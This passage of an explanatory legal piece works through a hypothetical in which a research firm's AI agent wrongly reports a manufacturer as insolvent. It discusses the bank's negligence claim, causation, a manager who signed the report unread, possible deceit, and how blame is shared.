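Suppose the bank also sues the research firm for £60,000 in interest and fees it lost when the manufacturer went elsewhere. The report was meant for readers like the bank, so the bank may well establish a duty of care, but it must also show that the firm's carelessness caused the loss. English courts usually decide this on the balance of probabilities. If the carelessness was the failure to review, and a competent reviewer would have had a 60 per cent chance of catching the error, the bank has proved causation. If the chance was only one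 in three, the rate at which Biro's physicians caught faulty drafts, the claim fails and the bank gets nothing.

The firm could therefore argue that human review is too unreliable to have made a difference. A judge may not be persuaded, since an insolvency is much easier to look up than most claims in a report. The bank could also argue that the firm shouldn't have published unchecked claims about insolvency, in which case it wouldn't matter how often reviewers catch errors. Even if the bank won, the court could reduce its damages because the bank didn't consult the register.

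### If a manager signed it unread

If a manager at the research firm had signed the report unread before the agent sent it, the false sentence and the manufacturer's loss would be the same. The firm would still have to correct the report and would most likely still pay.

The manager now has to explain why she signed. She authorised the publication, so the manufacturer could sue her personally as well as the firm, though it would have little reason to if the firm can pay. Her signature also strengthens the bank's position, because readers can reasonably take a named manager's approval as a sign that someone checked the report. The bank's own failure to check therefore looks less careless.

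It could also support a claim of deceit. Since 1889, English law has treated a false statement as fraudulent if its maker was reckless about whether it was true. A manager who signed while thinking the report might well be wrong could fall within this rule, provided she meant lenders to rely on it. If she honestly trusted the agent because its last 50 reports had been accurate, she was probably only negligent.

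How much blame a manager deserves for signing a report that nobody reviewed depends on what she could have done. If she had a free afternoon and knew that the AI agent had confused two companies before, she deserves a good deal of blame. If the firm gave her 15 reports to sign before noon and no access to the sources, most of the blame belongs to whoever set that schedule, though she should be able to produce the emails in which she asked for more time.
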